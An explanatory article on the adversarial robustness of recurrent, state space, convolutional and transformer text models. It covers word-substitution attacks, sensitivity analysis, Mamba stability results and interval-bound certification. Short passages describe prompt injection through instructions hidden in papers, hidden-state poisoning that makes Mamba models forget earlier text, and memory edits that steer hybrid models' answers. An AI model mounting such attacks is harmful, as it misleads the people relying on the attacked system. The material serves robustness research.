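# Adversarial robustness of recurrent and state space models for text, compared with convolutional networks and transformers

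## The four kinds of model and the attacks they face

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine learning model keeps giving correct answers when somebody alters its input to make it err. The altered input is called an adversarial example if a person would still read it the same way. The best-known examples come from image recognition, but there are many in text too. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, describe a film review that contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". Their classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, rated it negative, but replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the rating to positive.

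How easily such flips happen may depend on how the network processes a text. Recurrent networks, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory) is the best known, and state space models such as S4 and Mamba process a text in order and keep information about it in a hidden state, a vector of fixed size. Convolutional networks process many short stretches of the text in parallel, and transformers compare every word with every other. Intuition alone doesn't settle whether a fixed-size state makes a model easier to attack. A changed word's effect on the state carries over into later steps, but a state that gradually loses old information also loses that effect.

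All of these networks first turn each word (or token, which in modern language models is often only a piece of a word) into a word vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers. Words used in similar ways tend to have vectors close together. A sentence of L words becomes a sequence of vectors x_1, …, x_L. A final layer turns the network's output into one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. The architectures differ in how they compute that output from the word vectors.

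### Networks with a hidden state

An LSTM carries two vectors from word to word, a cell state c and a hidden state h. In nearly the notation of Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, word number t updates them as follows:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content g_t is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the result passes into h_t. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes it at every word from the current word vector and the previous hidden state: f_t = σ(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b). Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range, and W, U and b are learned weights.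 The other gates have the same form with their own weights, and g_t uses tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, in place of σ. Strictly speaking, an LSTM's memory is the pair of c and h, though people often call both the "hidden state".

The forget gate has the most influence on how long an LSTM retains information. If the gate stays at 0.95 for a coordinate, about 36% of that coordinate's original value is left after 20 words. At 0.5, about a millionth is left. However, the LSTM classifiers in both papers are bidirectional. A second LSTM runs over the text from the last word to the first, and the classifier uses both, so a word near the end of a review is one of the first words the second LSTM processes.

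S4 does away with the gates. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, built it on a linear rule that control engineers have used for decades:

h_t = A h_(t-1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

In this rule x_t is a single number, one coordinate of the word vector, because the layer treats each coordinate separately. The hidden state h_t holds N numbers. The N × N matrix A determines how the state changes from one step to the next, B maps the input into the state, and C maps the state to the output y_t. A further term, D x_t, passes the input directly to the output, but most authors omit it from the formulas. The rule was originally an equation for continuous signals. A step size Δ, the same for every word, converts it into the word-by-word form, so the A and B above already include Δ.

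Starting from an empty state and working forward gives

y_1 = CB x_1

y_2 = CAB x_1 + CB x_2

y_3 = CA²B x_1 + CAB x_2 + CB x_3

The weight on a word depends only on how many steps ago it came. The list of weights, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, is a convolution kernel as long as the text. In the smallest case, with N = 1, A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, the kernel is 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73. So an S4 layer is both a recurrent network and a convolution. Engineers use the convolution for training, because computers can run it in parallel, and the recurrence for producing text one token at a time. Accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of A. In earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite, replacing a random A with one derived for memorising a signal raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel. A whole S4 network isn't linear, though, because it has nonlinear functions between its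 layers.

Weights that depend only on distance suit language badly, because it matters a great deal which word came five steps ago. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, showed the problem on an artificial task, selective copying, in which a network has to reproduce certain tokens and ignore fillers scattered between them at random. A plain S4 network reached 18.3% accuracy. The same network with their modified layer reached 97.0%. The modification, which they call selectivity, makes the update rule depend on the current token:

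h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t, where A_t = exp(Δ_t A)

y_t = C_t h_t

The layer computes the step size Δ_t from the current token by applying a learned linear map and then the function log(1 + e^z), which keeps the result positive. B_t and C_t also vary with the token, but A stays fixed. The entries of A are negative, so each factor exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1 and works like a forget gate. For an entry of −1, a token with Δ_t = 0.01 leaves 99% of the state in place, while a token with Δ_t = 5 leaves less than 1%. Gu and Dao prove that in the one-dimensional case the rule is exactly a gated update, h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t, where g_t is an ordinary sigmoid gate.

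Because Mamba's weights change from token to token, it has no fixed convolution kernel, so results about S4 that depend on the kernel do not automatically apply to Mamba. An LSTM gate depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, whereas Mamba's step size depends only on the current token, so whoever chooses the tokens has fairly direct control over what the layer forgets. The contrast is not absolute, since in deeper layers the vector for the current token already contains traces of earlier ones. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, exploit this control by inserting a short text that makes a state space model lose information from earlier text.

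### Convolution and attention

A text CNN (convolutional neural network) slides short filters along the sentence. For a filter three words wide,

z_t = ReLU(W_0 x_t + W_1 x_(t+1) + W_2 x_(t+2) + b)

p = max(z_1, z_2, …, z_(L-2))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A 20-word sentence contains 18 three-word windows, and any one word appears in at most three of them. After training, a filter might respond strongly to phrases like "not very good". The second line is max-pooling, which keeps each filter's strongest response and discards the rest, along with any record of where in the sentence the strongest one occurred. The text CNN that Jia and colleagues tested instead averages responses over positions, so every window contributes a little. An S4 layer is also a convolution, but its kernel spans the whole text rather than a few words.

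Transformers rest on self-attention. From the vector at each position i the layer computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, using three learned matrices. Then

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The dot product q_i · k_j scores how relevant word j is to position i, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. The first line, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Swapping one word changes its key and value, and also shifts the weights on all the other words because the weights must add up to 1. In a language model that writes text from left to right, position i uses only itself and earlier positions.

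Gu and Dao contrast attention with recurrent models in terms of compression. Attention keeps something for every earlier token instead of compressing the text, so its memory use grows with the text's length. A recurrent model uses a constant amount of computation per token, but it is only as good as its compression. An attention layer can access an early word at any later point, while an LSTM or Mamba layer has only what remains in its state.

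### What the attacker may change

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate which changes do the most harm. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts and see the model's answers.

Among attacks on text classifiers, word substitution is the most common, according to Bouri and Saoud. Let the text be w_1, …, w_L. Each position i has a set S_i, which contains the original word w_i and its listed near-synonyms. The attacker picks one word from each set, so the permitted inputs are all the combinations:

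P(w) = { (w′_1, …, w′_L) : w′_i ∈ S_i for every i }

The model is robust on this text if it gives the correct label for every member of P(w), the original included.

Jia and colleagues choose synonyms for each word by taking up to eight of its nearest neighbours, within a maximum distance, in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. At test time they also exclude swaps that make the sentence much less probable under a language model. The substitutes are looser than "synonym" suggests. One successful attack changed 15 words of a review, including turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". The two sentences are not equivalent, but a person would still call the review negative, which is the condition that counts.

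If a text has 20 words and each has eight synonyms, there are nine choices at each position, so P(w) has 9^20 members, about 1.2 × 10^19. A computer that classified a million variants a second would need about 385,000 years to check them all. Real texts are longer, and for IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews for this kind of work, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 permitted variants per review and a maximum of 10^271.

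Giving all synonyms the same word vector would stop swaps from changing a model's output, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because synonyms form chains. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours in turn, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier built that way could hardly distinguish praise from complaint, so researchers either search P(w) for a harmful variant or try to prove that it contains none.

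Attacks can also use character noise, meaning typos and swapped letters. Spell checkers can often undo these changes, as Bouri and Saoud note, but a word has more possible typos than listed synonyms. Paraphrase attacks rewrite whole sentences, and the set of permitted paraphrases is hard even to specify.

Insertion deserves more attention in models with a hidden state. After a substitution, word 7 of the altered text still lines up with word 7 of the original, so the two runs can be compared step by step. If an attacker inserts a word at position 3, every later word arrives one step late, after an extra update of the state. In a CNN with max-pooling, only the windows around the insertion change. The others shift position, which does not affect the maximum. Most of the mathematics for text assumes substitution. Bouri and Saoud limit their method to substitutions that keep the length fixed,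 and Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work. In modern language models, even a one-word substitution can change the number of steps, because rarer words are split into several tokens.

Language models also face a different threat, prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or a document. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that people have already hidden such instructions in scientific papers, which literature review tools then feed to a model. Prompt injection is not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because a person who read the whole prompt would see the added text. The attacker is also not restricted to a set of synonyms and has no natural limit on what to write, so a proof about synonym swaps does not cover it.

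### Measuring and improving robustness

Suppose a classifier gets nine out of ten test reviews right. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that it classifies correctly, is 90%. An attack then searches P(w) for each of the nine and finds a harmful variant for three, so accuracy under attack is 60%. This is an upper bound on the share of reviews that the classifier gets right under every allowed variant, because the search tried only a minute fraction of the combinations and a better search might break more reviews. Other methods try to prove that no harmful variant exists. One is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. If the proof succeeds for four reviews, certified accuracy is 40%. This is a lower bound on the same share, because a failed proof may only mean that the limits were too loose.

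Two reviews are left over, which nobody has broken and nobody has proved safe. True robust accuracy, the share of reviews on which no permitted combination at all leads to an error, is therefore 40%, 50% or 60%. A stronger attack can bring the upper limit down and a tighter proof can push the lower one up:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

The bracket holds only if all the figures refer to the same reviews and the same synonym sets, and in practice they may not. Of the attacks that Bouri and Saoud ran, one takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, another from the word-meaning database HowNet, and others from a vector space. Accuracy under an attack that uses one synonym set is not an upper limit for a certificate computed over a different set. Comparing architectures is also difficult, because if LSTMs have lower certified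 accuracy than CNNs, the LSTMs may be weaker or the proof method may just be looser on them. Only the upper limit from attacks can help to distinguish these explanations, and a search that works badly on one architecture will make that architecture look stronger than it is.

Adversarial training is the most direct way to improve robustness. At each training step, an attack looks for the most harmful permitted variant of each example, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that variant. Training therefore minimises the average over examples of max loss(w′), with the maximum taken over all w′ in P(w), whereas ordinary training minimises the average of loss(w). The attack has to be rerun at each step because the weights change. This is practical for images, since the gradient of the loss can be used to adjust each pixel. Words are discrete, so the attack has to search among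 the variants. The search that Jia and colleagues used took over three hours on 1,000 reviews, so a single pass through IMDB's 25,000 training reviews would take more than three days. They left adversarial training out of their comparison because it was too slow. As a baseline they used data augmentation, which adds a few random variants of each example to the training set.

Later methods speed up the inner attack with gradients, or train against the whole region spanned by the vectors of a word and its synonyms. According to Bouri and Saoud, these methods still require much more computation than ordinary training. Training against a fast attack can also leave a model vulnerable to a slower, more thorough one, as Jia and colleagues note from earlier work on typos. Adversarial training alone provides no proof of robustness.

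### State space layers in current language models

Most of the certification work concerns small classifiers, but state space layers have since moved into large language models, mostly in hybrids that mix them with attention. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an openly released model with 120.6 billion parameters and 88 layers. Most of the layers are either Mamba-2 blocks or expert layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mamba-2 is a successor to Mamba with a simpler transition matrix. A limited number of attention layers connect distant tokens directly. The design favors Mamba-2 blocks over attention because they need only a state of constant size while the model generates text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the same design to 550 billion parameters. IBM's Granite 4.0 family includes hybrids of 3 to 32 billion parameters, which IBM's *Hybrid thinking*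 describes as mainly state space layers with an occasional transformer layer. In Jamba, the hybrid family that Le Mercier and colleagues attacked, Mamba blocks make up seven eighths of the architecture.

Attention layers have a disproportionate effect on the answers hybrids give, at least when the model has to look something up. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested hybrids on questions that take two look-ups, such as "The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden. Where is the ball?" In Nemotron-H, an older NVIDIA hybrid, only four of the 28 layers that pass information between tokens are attention layers, but those four accounted for 95% of the step from the intermediate name to the final answer. The recurrent layers can also affect the answer. In four of seven hybrids, when Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the recurrent layers' memory after the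 last attention layer, the answer moved towards that fact. An attacker who can change that memory could therefore influence the answer with no attention layer left to correct it.

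## Theory: how the effect of one changed word spreads

Suppose an attacker swaps one word in a 200-word review, changing its vector from x_k to x_k + δ. How much of δ reaches the final layer depends on the architecture, and the update rules are simple enough that we can work out most of the answer by hand.

### The derivative product in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network the changed word alters the state at step k, that state alters the next one, and so on to the end of the text. By the chain rule these effects multiply:

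∂h_L/∂x_k = J_L J_(L-1) … J_(k+1) · ∂h_k/∂x_k, where J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_(t-1)

Each entry of the matrix J_t is the derivative of one coordinate of the new state with respect to one coordinate of the old state. Researchers know the product of these matrices mainly from training, where it causes vanishing and exploding gradients. As *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes, the same matrices govern both how a disturbance travels forward through the text and how the training signal travels back, so results about one carry over to the other.

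Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, compare the product of the J_t matrices to a product of ordinary numbers, which can shrink to zero or explode. In a plain recurrent network, h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b), J_t is W with each row multiplied by a slope of tanh, and those slopes never exceed 1. One step can therefore stretch a disturbance by at most the largest singular value of W, the most that W can stretch any vector. If that value is 0.9, the effect of a word shrinks at least as fast as 0.9^(L-k). If it is above 1, the effect may grow but doesn't have to, because the slope of tanh is close to 0 for inputs far from zero. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) points out that how fast a signal fades also depends on the input data. The same swap can therefore fade in one review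 and persist in another.

Pascanu and colleagues state their condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W, although the inequality in their proof needs the largest singular value. The difference matters for texts of ordinary length. In a linear network with the matrix

W = [0.5 10; 0 0.5]

both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of size 1 in the second coordinate grows to about 10 after one step, is still about 5 after four steps, and only drops below 1 at the eighth. An attacker who changes a word four steps before the end benefits from the growth and never sees the decay.

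For an LSTM, the corresponding one-step derivative of the cell state is

∂c_t/∂c_(t-1) = diag(f_t) + R_t

The first term, the forget gate, is the direct route from the old cell state to the new one. R_t collects the indirect routes, in which the old cell state affects h_(t-1), which in turn affects the gates and the new content. If R_t is small, a change to word k fades at the same rate as the memory of that word, because both are multiplied by the later forget gates. The product of those gates can't exceed 1, so the direct route never amplifies a change. With every forget gate at 0.999, about 82% of a change to the first of 200 words reaches the end. LSTMs are designed to preserve early information this way, since a network can't use the first word at the end unless that word still affects the final state.

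A forget gate near 1 is also hard to change, which helps robustness. The slope of the sigmoid is f(1 − f), which equals 0.25 at f = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at f = 0.99, so a later swap has little influence on a gate that is almost fully open. Any amplification in an LSTM has to come through R_t. For example, if a changed word lowers a later forget gate by 0.1 while the cell holds the value 5, the cell's value falls by 0.5.

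This analysis describes small changes, but a word swap is a jump from one vector to another, and the derivative can be very different at the two vectors. Every coordinate of h_t lies between −1 and 1, so two runs of the network can never differ by more than 2 in any coordinate, however large the product of derivatives gets.

### A 200-word example

S4 needs no such caution within a single layer, because its rule is linear. J_t is the same matrix A at every step, and a change δ at word k changes the last output by exactly C A^(L-k) B δ, whatever the other words are and however large δ is. If the attacker may change every word by up to one unit, the worst total is the gain:

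gain = |CB| + |CAB| + |CA²B| + … + |CA^(L-1)B|

The attacker reaches it by choosing the sign of each change to match the sign of the kernel at that position.

When the state is a single number, the model is h_t = a h_(t-1) + b x_t and y_t = c h_t. With b = c = 1 and 200 words, the first word's effect on the last output is a^199, and the gain is (1 − a^200)/(1 − a).

| a | Effect of the first word on the last output | Worst effect of five changed words | Gain (all 200 words changed) |
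|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 × 10^-10 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 4.9 | 87 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 181 |

The same number, a^199, measures both how much of the first word the layer still retains at the end and how much an attacker can achieve by changing that word. A layer with a = 0.9 is almost immune to changes in the first 150 words because it retains almost nothing of them. Longer memory therefore makes the layer more sensitive to changes in early words. Pascanu and colleagues found the same trade-off when studying training. A penalty that keeps the recurrent weights small prevents exploding gradients, but it also makes information decay exponentially fast, so the network cannot hold long-term memories. Wang and co-authors proved a related decay with distance for state space models, which they tested on images read as sequences.

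The third column of the table is a reason not to overstate the importance of the fourth. Many successful attacks change only a few words, and five well-placed swaps do nearly as much damage at a = 0.9 as at a = 0.999. Long memory mostly gives an attacker more positions to choose from. At a = 0.9, a word 44 or more steps from the end has less than 1% of the last word's influence, whereas at a = 0.999 an attacker can use any position in the review.

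The exposed positions also depend on how the classifier uses the layer's outputs. If it averages all 200 outputs instead of taking the last one, the first word contributes to every output and the last word to only one. The first word's effect on the average is 0.05, 0.43 and 0.91 for the three values of a, and the last word's is 0.005 in each case.

A large gain doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. If every word of a positive review adds 0.1, the evidence accumulates at the same rate as the attack, so an attacker must shift every word by 0.1 to cancel it, whatever the value of a. Long memory does harm when the evidence is concentrated in a few words and the attacker can use all the others. With a close to 1, ten informative words worth 1 each supply about 10 units of evidence, while an attacker who can shift each of 190 neutral words by 0.1 can supply up to about 19 units against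 it.

The example is also much simpler than a real network, whose layers have many channels that training can make cancel. Suppose one channel has a = 0.99, another has a = 0.98, and the output is the first minus the second. The kernel is 0.99^j − 0.98^j, and the gain over 200 words is about 37. Adding up the gains of the separate channels would give 136. Any method that bounds channels separately will overstate the sensitivity of a network like this.

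Adding layers has the opposite effect. If the output of one a = 0.99 layer feeds directly into a second identical one, the kernel becomes (j + 1) × 0.99^j. The last word still has weight 1, but the first word now has weight 27, words about 100 steps from the end have weight 37, and the gain is close to 6,000. These figures would be far too high for trained networks, which rescale their vectors between layers and add connections that skip layers. Still, once layers are stacked, old words no longer necessarily matter less than recent ones.

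Nonlinearity can reduce the conflict between memory and sensitivity. Consider a single unit with h_t = tanh(2 h_(t-1) + u_t), where u_t is the input. Without input, it settles at either +0.96 or −0.96, so it can store one yes-or-no fact indefinitely. Near either value, a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. If the unit is at +0.96 and one word supplies an input of −1, the state drops to 0.72 and then recovers. If the word supplies −2, the state drops just below zero, and the unit then settles at −0.96. Pascanu and colleagues describe such cases as crossing the boundary between two attractors, the values to which a state returns. A network with this kind of memory recovers from small changes but fails abruptly on larger ones, and the derivative at the original text would not reveal those failures.

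### Convolution and attention

In a text CNN, changing one word affects only the few windows that contain it. Stacking m layers of three-word filters widens the reach to 2m + 1 words. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) give the standard bound on how much a convolutional network can amplify a change in its input, which is the product of the maximum amplification of each layer. The bound is easy to compute but can be far too high, and they note that calculating the exact maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

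Max-pooling then removes much of the remaining effect. Suppose a filter's strongest response in a review is 2.0 and its second strongest is 1.7. If a swap reduces the strongest response to 0.5, the pooled value falls by only 0.3, to 1.7. Raising the response in another window from 0.4 to 1.9 has no effect, because the attacker can increase the pooled value only by getting a response above 2.0. More generally, the pooled value never changes by more than the largest change in any single window, so the effects of swaps in different parts of the text don't add up, and the gain doesn't grow with the length of the text.

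Taking the maximum partly avoids the conflict in the scalar example. A recurrence can compute the same maximum, with m_t = max(m_(t-1), z_t), and so hold a strong early response until the end of any text without adding up small changes on the way. But this memory records only that a phrase like "not very good" occurred somewhere, and cannot connect a "not" with a "good" that lies outside the same window.

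In self-attention the number of steps between two words doesn't appear in the formula. Write W_V and W_K for the learned matrices that produce the values and keys. The effect of word j on the output at another position i is

∂output_i/∂x_j = a_ij [ W_V + (v_j − output_i) (q_i^T W_K) / √d ]

The first part of the effect is the change in the word's value, and the second is the shift in attention weights, which matters more if the word's value is far from the current average. Both parts scale with the word's attention weight, a_ij, so a word with 90% of the weight has a strong effect whether it is adjacent or 199 words away. Transformers receive information about position, and training may lead them to favour nearby words, but nothing forces the effect to fade with distance.

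Replacing a word that gets little attention can still do harm, because the substitute may get much more. If 200 words share the attention equally, each gets 0.5%. A substitute whose score is 5 points higher gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of each other word, which is 43% of the total. The output is still a weighted average of the values, so it stays within the range they span, but it can move a long way within that range.

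Kim and colleagues prove that this movement has no fixed speed limit. A function has a Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. They show that standard dot-product attention has no finite K when inputs may be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow when each word is a single number and the attention score between words i and j is α x_i x_j. Set x_i = 0. All scores for position i are then zero, all N words get equal weight, and the output is their plain average. The rate at which the output responds to a small change in x_i works out as

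α · Var(x_1, …, x_N) + 1/N

where Var is the variance. With three words at 0, M and −M and α = 1, this is 1 for M = 1, 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100. When the other words lie far apart, a slight nudge to x_i is enough to swing the attention from an even split to just one of them.

The lack of a global Lipschitz constant is less of a problem for text than it sounds, because a model has a finite vocabulary and its word vectors therefore have a maximum length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes this point about transformer inputs in general and treats the missing constant as a minor limitation in practice. A finite constant exists once the inputs stay within a fixed range, although Kim and colleagues object that it then depends on the range. The known bounds for attention also grow with sequence length, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*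 (2026). A constant of several thousand is of little use for proving that a synonym swap is safe.

Kim and colleagues also propose a variant that scores words by the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix for both. Unlike dot-product attention, this variant has a finite constant for all inputs. When every coordinate may change by one unit, as in the definition of the gain, their bound grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The gain of a linear recurrence with a close to 1 grows almost in proportion to length. This comparison shows what attention can be made to do, but it doesn't describe deployed models, because standard transformers use the dot product.

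### Mamba and Lyapunov stability

In S4 a changed word adds something to the state. In Mamba it also changes what happens to the state already there. Take one coordinate, h_t = a_t h_(t-1) + b_t x_t, where a_t and b_t depend on the token, and mark the values after a swap at position k with a prime:

h′_k − h_k = (a′_k − a_k) h_(k-1) + (b′_k x′_k − b_k x_k)

The first term is zero for S4, but for Mamba it is proportional to the state accumulated so far. If that state is 10 and the swap lowers a_k from 0.99 to 0.90, this term makes the new state 0.9 lower than it would have been without the swap, even if the two words are nearly identical as inputs.

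With several swaps, the changed factors multiply. Suppose an attacker replaces the last 20 words of a 200-word text and each replacement lowers a_t from 0.99 to 0.95. The layer then keeps 36% of what it held before those words instead of 82%. In S4, the same swaps would add 20 new terms to the state and leave the contribution of the first 180 words unchanged. Qi and co-authors based a theorem about output errors on this difference and tested it on images. Hidden state poisoning, the attack by Le Mercier and colleagues, erases the state on purpose. A swap can also make the layer keep more of its state, when the substitute keeps a_t near 1 where the original word would have cleared it.

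In a model with several Mamba layers, a single swap is enough to change many of the factors a_t, because the first layer passes traces of the changed word to every later position and the second layer computes its own a_t from those altered vectors. Mamba, like attention, also has no global Lipschitz constant. B_t and C_t are linear functions of the token, so the current token's direct contribution to the output, C_t B_t x_t, is cubic in the token, and its slope has no upper limit as the input grows. As with attention, a finite vocabulary bounds this slope in practice.

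Against this stands a result that sounds like a guarantee. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2025), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that small disturbances to a Mamba layer do not grow exponentially. Their tool is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is the average growth rate per step of the derivative product:

λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T J_(T-1) … J_1‖ as T → ∞

A positive exponent λ means that two nearby states separate exponentially, as in a chaotic system. In Mamba, each J_t is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(Δ_t A), so the product of these matrices is the exponential of a sum. The exponent λ is then the average step size multiplied by the entry of A for the slowest-decaying coordinate. Since step sizes are nonnegative and the entries of A are nonpositive, λ ≤ 0. A second theorem extends this result to the outputs.

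The proof depends only on these signs of the weights, so the result holds for every Mamba layer, trained or untrained, and can't be used to tell a robust model from a fragile one. The scalar layers in the table have exponents of about −0.105, −0.010 and −0.001, so all three are stable in this sense, but their gains range from 10 to 181. At a = 1 the exponent is 0, which is still within the theorem's bound, and the gain equals the number of words.

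A more serious gap for text is that the proof differentiates only with respect to the state and takes the step sizes as given. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026) distinguish a token's two roles, setting the update rule and driving the state. They say that arguments based on Lyapunov exponents treat the recurrence as a fixed system for each input. An attacker who swaps a token replaces that system with another, and the calculation omits the resulting term (a′_k − a_k) h_(k-1).

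The experiments concern rounding errors, not altered text. Engineers save memory by doing most calculations with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and some worried that a recurrence might compound the lost precision. In a 2024 preprint, Halloran and colleagues measured how much the switch to 16-bit numbers changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Without further training, the accuracy of Mamba models changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points in one 16-bit format (FP16) and 0.48 in another (BF16). The changes were similar for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, at 0.13 and 0.41.

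The gap was clearer after instruction fine-tuning with 16-bit numbers and a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The differences from full-precision fine-tuning averaged 0.10 and 0.18 points for Mamba, 0.14 and 0.28 for Pythia, and 0.54 and 0.33 for OpenELM, another transformer family. These are differences in overall accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. The preprint leaves adversarial robustness to later work.

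Rounding errors also have a much smaller effect than an attack, even if both can change every input by the same amount. In the scalar layer with a = 0.999, 200 errors of equal size and random sign mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically about 13 times that of a single error. An attacker who chooses the signs can raise this to 181 times. A word swap is also usually far larger than a rounding error.

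Zubić and Scaramuzza found some direct evidence that internal stability need not carry over to the output. They trained a forecasting model that combines a Mamba branch with an attention branch, and penalized violations of a stability condition in the Mamba branch. Across 28 combinations of dataset and forecasting horizon, the penalty cut violations by about 92% and left the error on clean data almost unchanged. When they disturbed the inputs with noise, spikes and missing stretches, the penalty improved the internal measures of stability but did not make the forecasts more accurate. The data were time series such as electricity use and traffic, and the disturbances were random, so it remains open whether such a penalty would help a text model against words chosen by an attacker.

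## Certification of LSTM classifiers compared with convolutional networks and transformers

Researchers have generally been able to certify fewer texts for LSTMs than for CNNs. The share of that gap due to the proofs rather than the networks depends on where the proofs lose precision.

### Interval bound propagation

In 2019, Jia and colleagues brought interval bound propagation (IBP) from image classification to text, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*.

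The calculation starts with the word vectors. If "good" can be replaced by "great" or "fine", each coordinate at that position ranges from the smallest to the largest value among the three vectors. These ranges form a box that contains all three vectors, but also points that don't correspond to any word. For two synonyms with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose the inputs x to a linear layer z = a·x + b have lower limits l and upper limits u. Then z lies between m − r and m + r, where

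m = a·(l + u)/2 + b

r = |a|·(u − l)/2

Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU never decrease as their input grows, so IBP applies them to the input's lower and upper limits. To multiply two uncertain numbers, it computes the four products of their limits and keeps the smallest and the largest. LSTMs need this product rule for their gates, but CNNs don't. Jia and colleagues worked out this rule and one for softmax so that IBP could handle LSTMs and attention.

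The last step of IBP gives an interval for each label's score. If the lower end of the correct label's interval is above the upper end of every other label's interval, no permitted variant can change the answer. This is a proof because the intervals always contain every reachable value. They usually contain unreachable values as well, because IBP does not track how numbers depend on each other. For example, if an earlier layer always makes two numbers equal, and both lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP gives it the interval from −1 to 1.

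### Three steps of an LSTM by hand

Consider an invented LSTM whose state is a single number. All its gates depend on s_t = x_t + h_(t-1):

i_t = σ(s_t), f_t = σ(−s_t) = 1 − i_t, g_t = tanh(s_t)

c_t = f_t c_(t-1) + i_t g_t

h_t = 0.9 tanh(c_t)

The output gate is fixed at 0.9 to simplify the arithmetic. The attacker may choose any x_t between 0.5 and 1 at each of three steps. The unaltered text before these steps gives c_0 = 0.5 and h_0 = 0.416.

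At step 1, s_1 lies between 0.916 and 1.416. The input gate is then between 0.71 and 0.80, the forget gate between 0.20 and 0.29, and the new content between 0.72 and 0.89. IBP uses the smallest values of both gates for the lower limit of c_1, which gives 0.61, and the largest values of both for the upper limit, which gives 0.86. No word can produce either combination, because the two gates in this cell add up to 1. The range that words can produce is 0.66 to 0.81.

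Step 2 starts from the inflated intervals for c_1 and h_1 and treats them as unrelated, although h_1 is a function of c_1. IBP now bounds c_2 between 0.65 and 1.01, a range 0.35 wide. The true range is 0.16 wide, but IBP would still give a range 0.31 wide if step 2 started from the exact limits for c_1 and h_1. So most of the excess comes from the products within step 2, and the rest comes from step 1.

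| Step | Exact range of c_t | IBP interval for c_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 to 0.81 | 0.61 to 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.65 to 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.67 to 1.06 |

Suppose the classifier labels the review positive whenever h_3 is above 0.55. The lowest h_3 that any choice of words produces is 0.585, so the label is always positive. IBP's lower bound is 0.525, so IBP cannot prove this.

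As the text gets longer, the interval in this cell levels off at a width of about 0.41, because the forget gate is always below 0.3 and discards most of the accumulated slack. A forget gate near 1 would preserve it. For example, if each step adds 0.01 of slack and the gate keeps 99% of the existing slack, the total approaches 1. So the gate settings that give an LSTM a long memory also make it harder to certify with IBP, even when the network is robust.

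A CNN avoids most of this. In the text CNN that Jia and colleagues used, every word goes through one convolution, an average and a small feedforward network, whether the review has 20 words or 200. The weights are fixed numbers, so IBP never has to multiply two uncertain quantities. In an LSTM, the first of 200 words goes through up to 200 cell updates with three products each. (S4, whose layers are linear, can use its convolution form to avoid the problem within a layer.)

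### IBP training on film reviews

Applied to an ordinary network, IBP proves almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to be easy to certify, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper limit on the worst-case loss

with κ at 0.8 for IMDB. They began with tiny boxes around the word vectors and enlarged them to full size during training.

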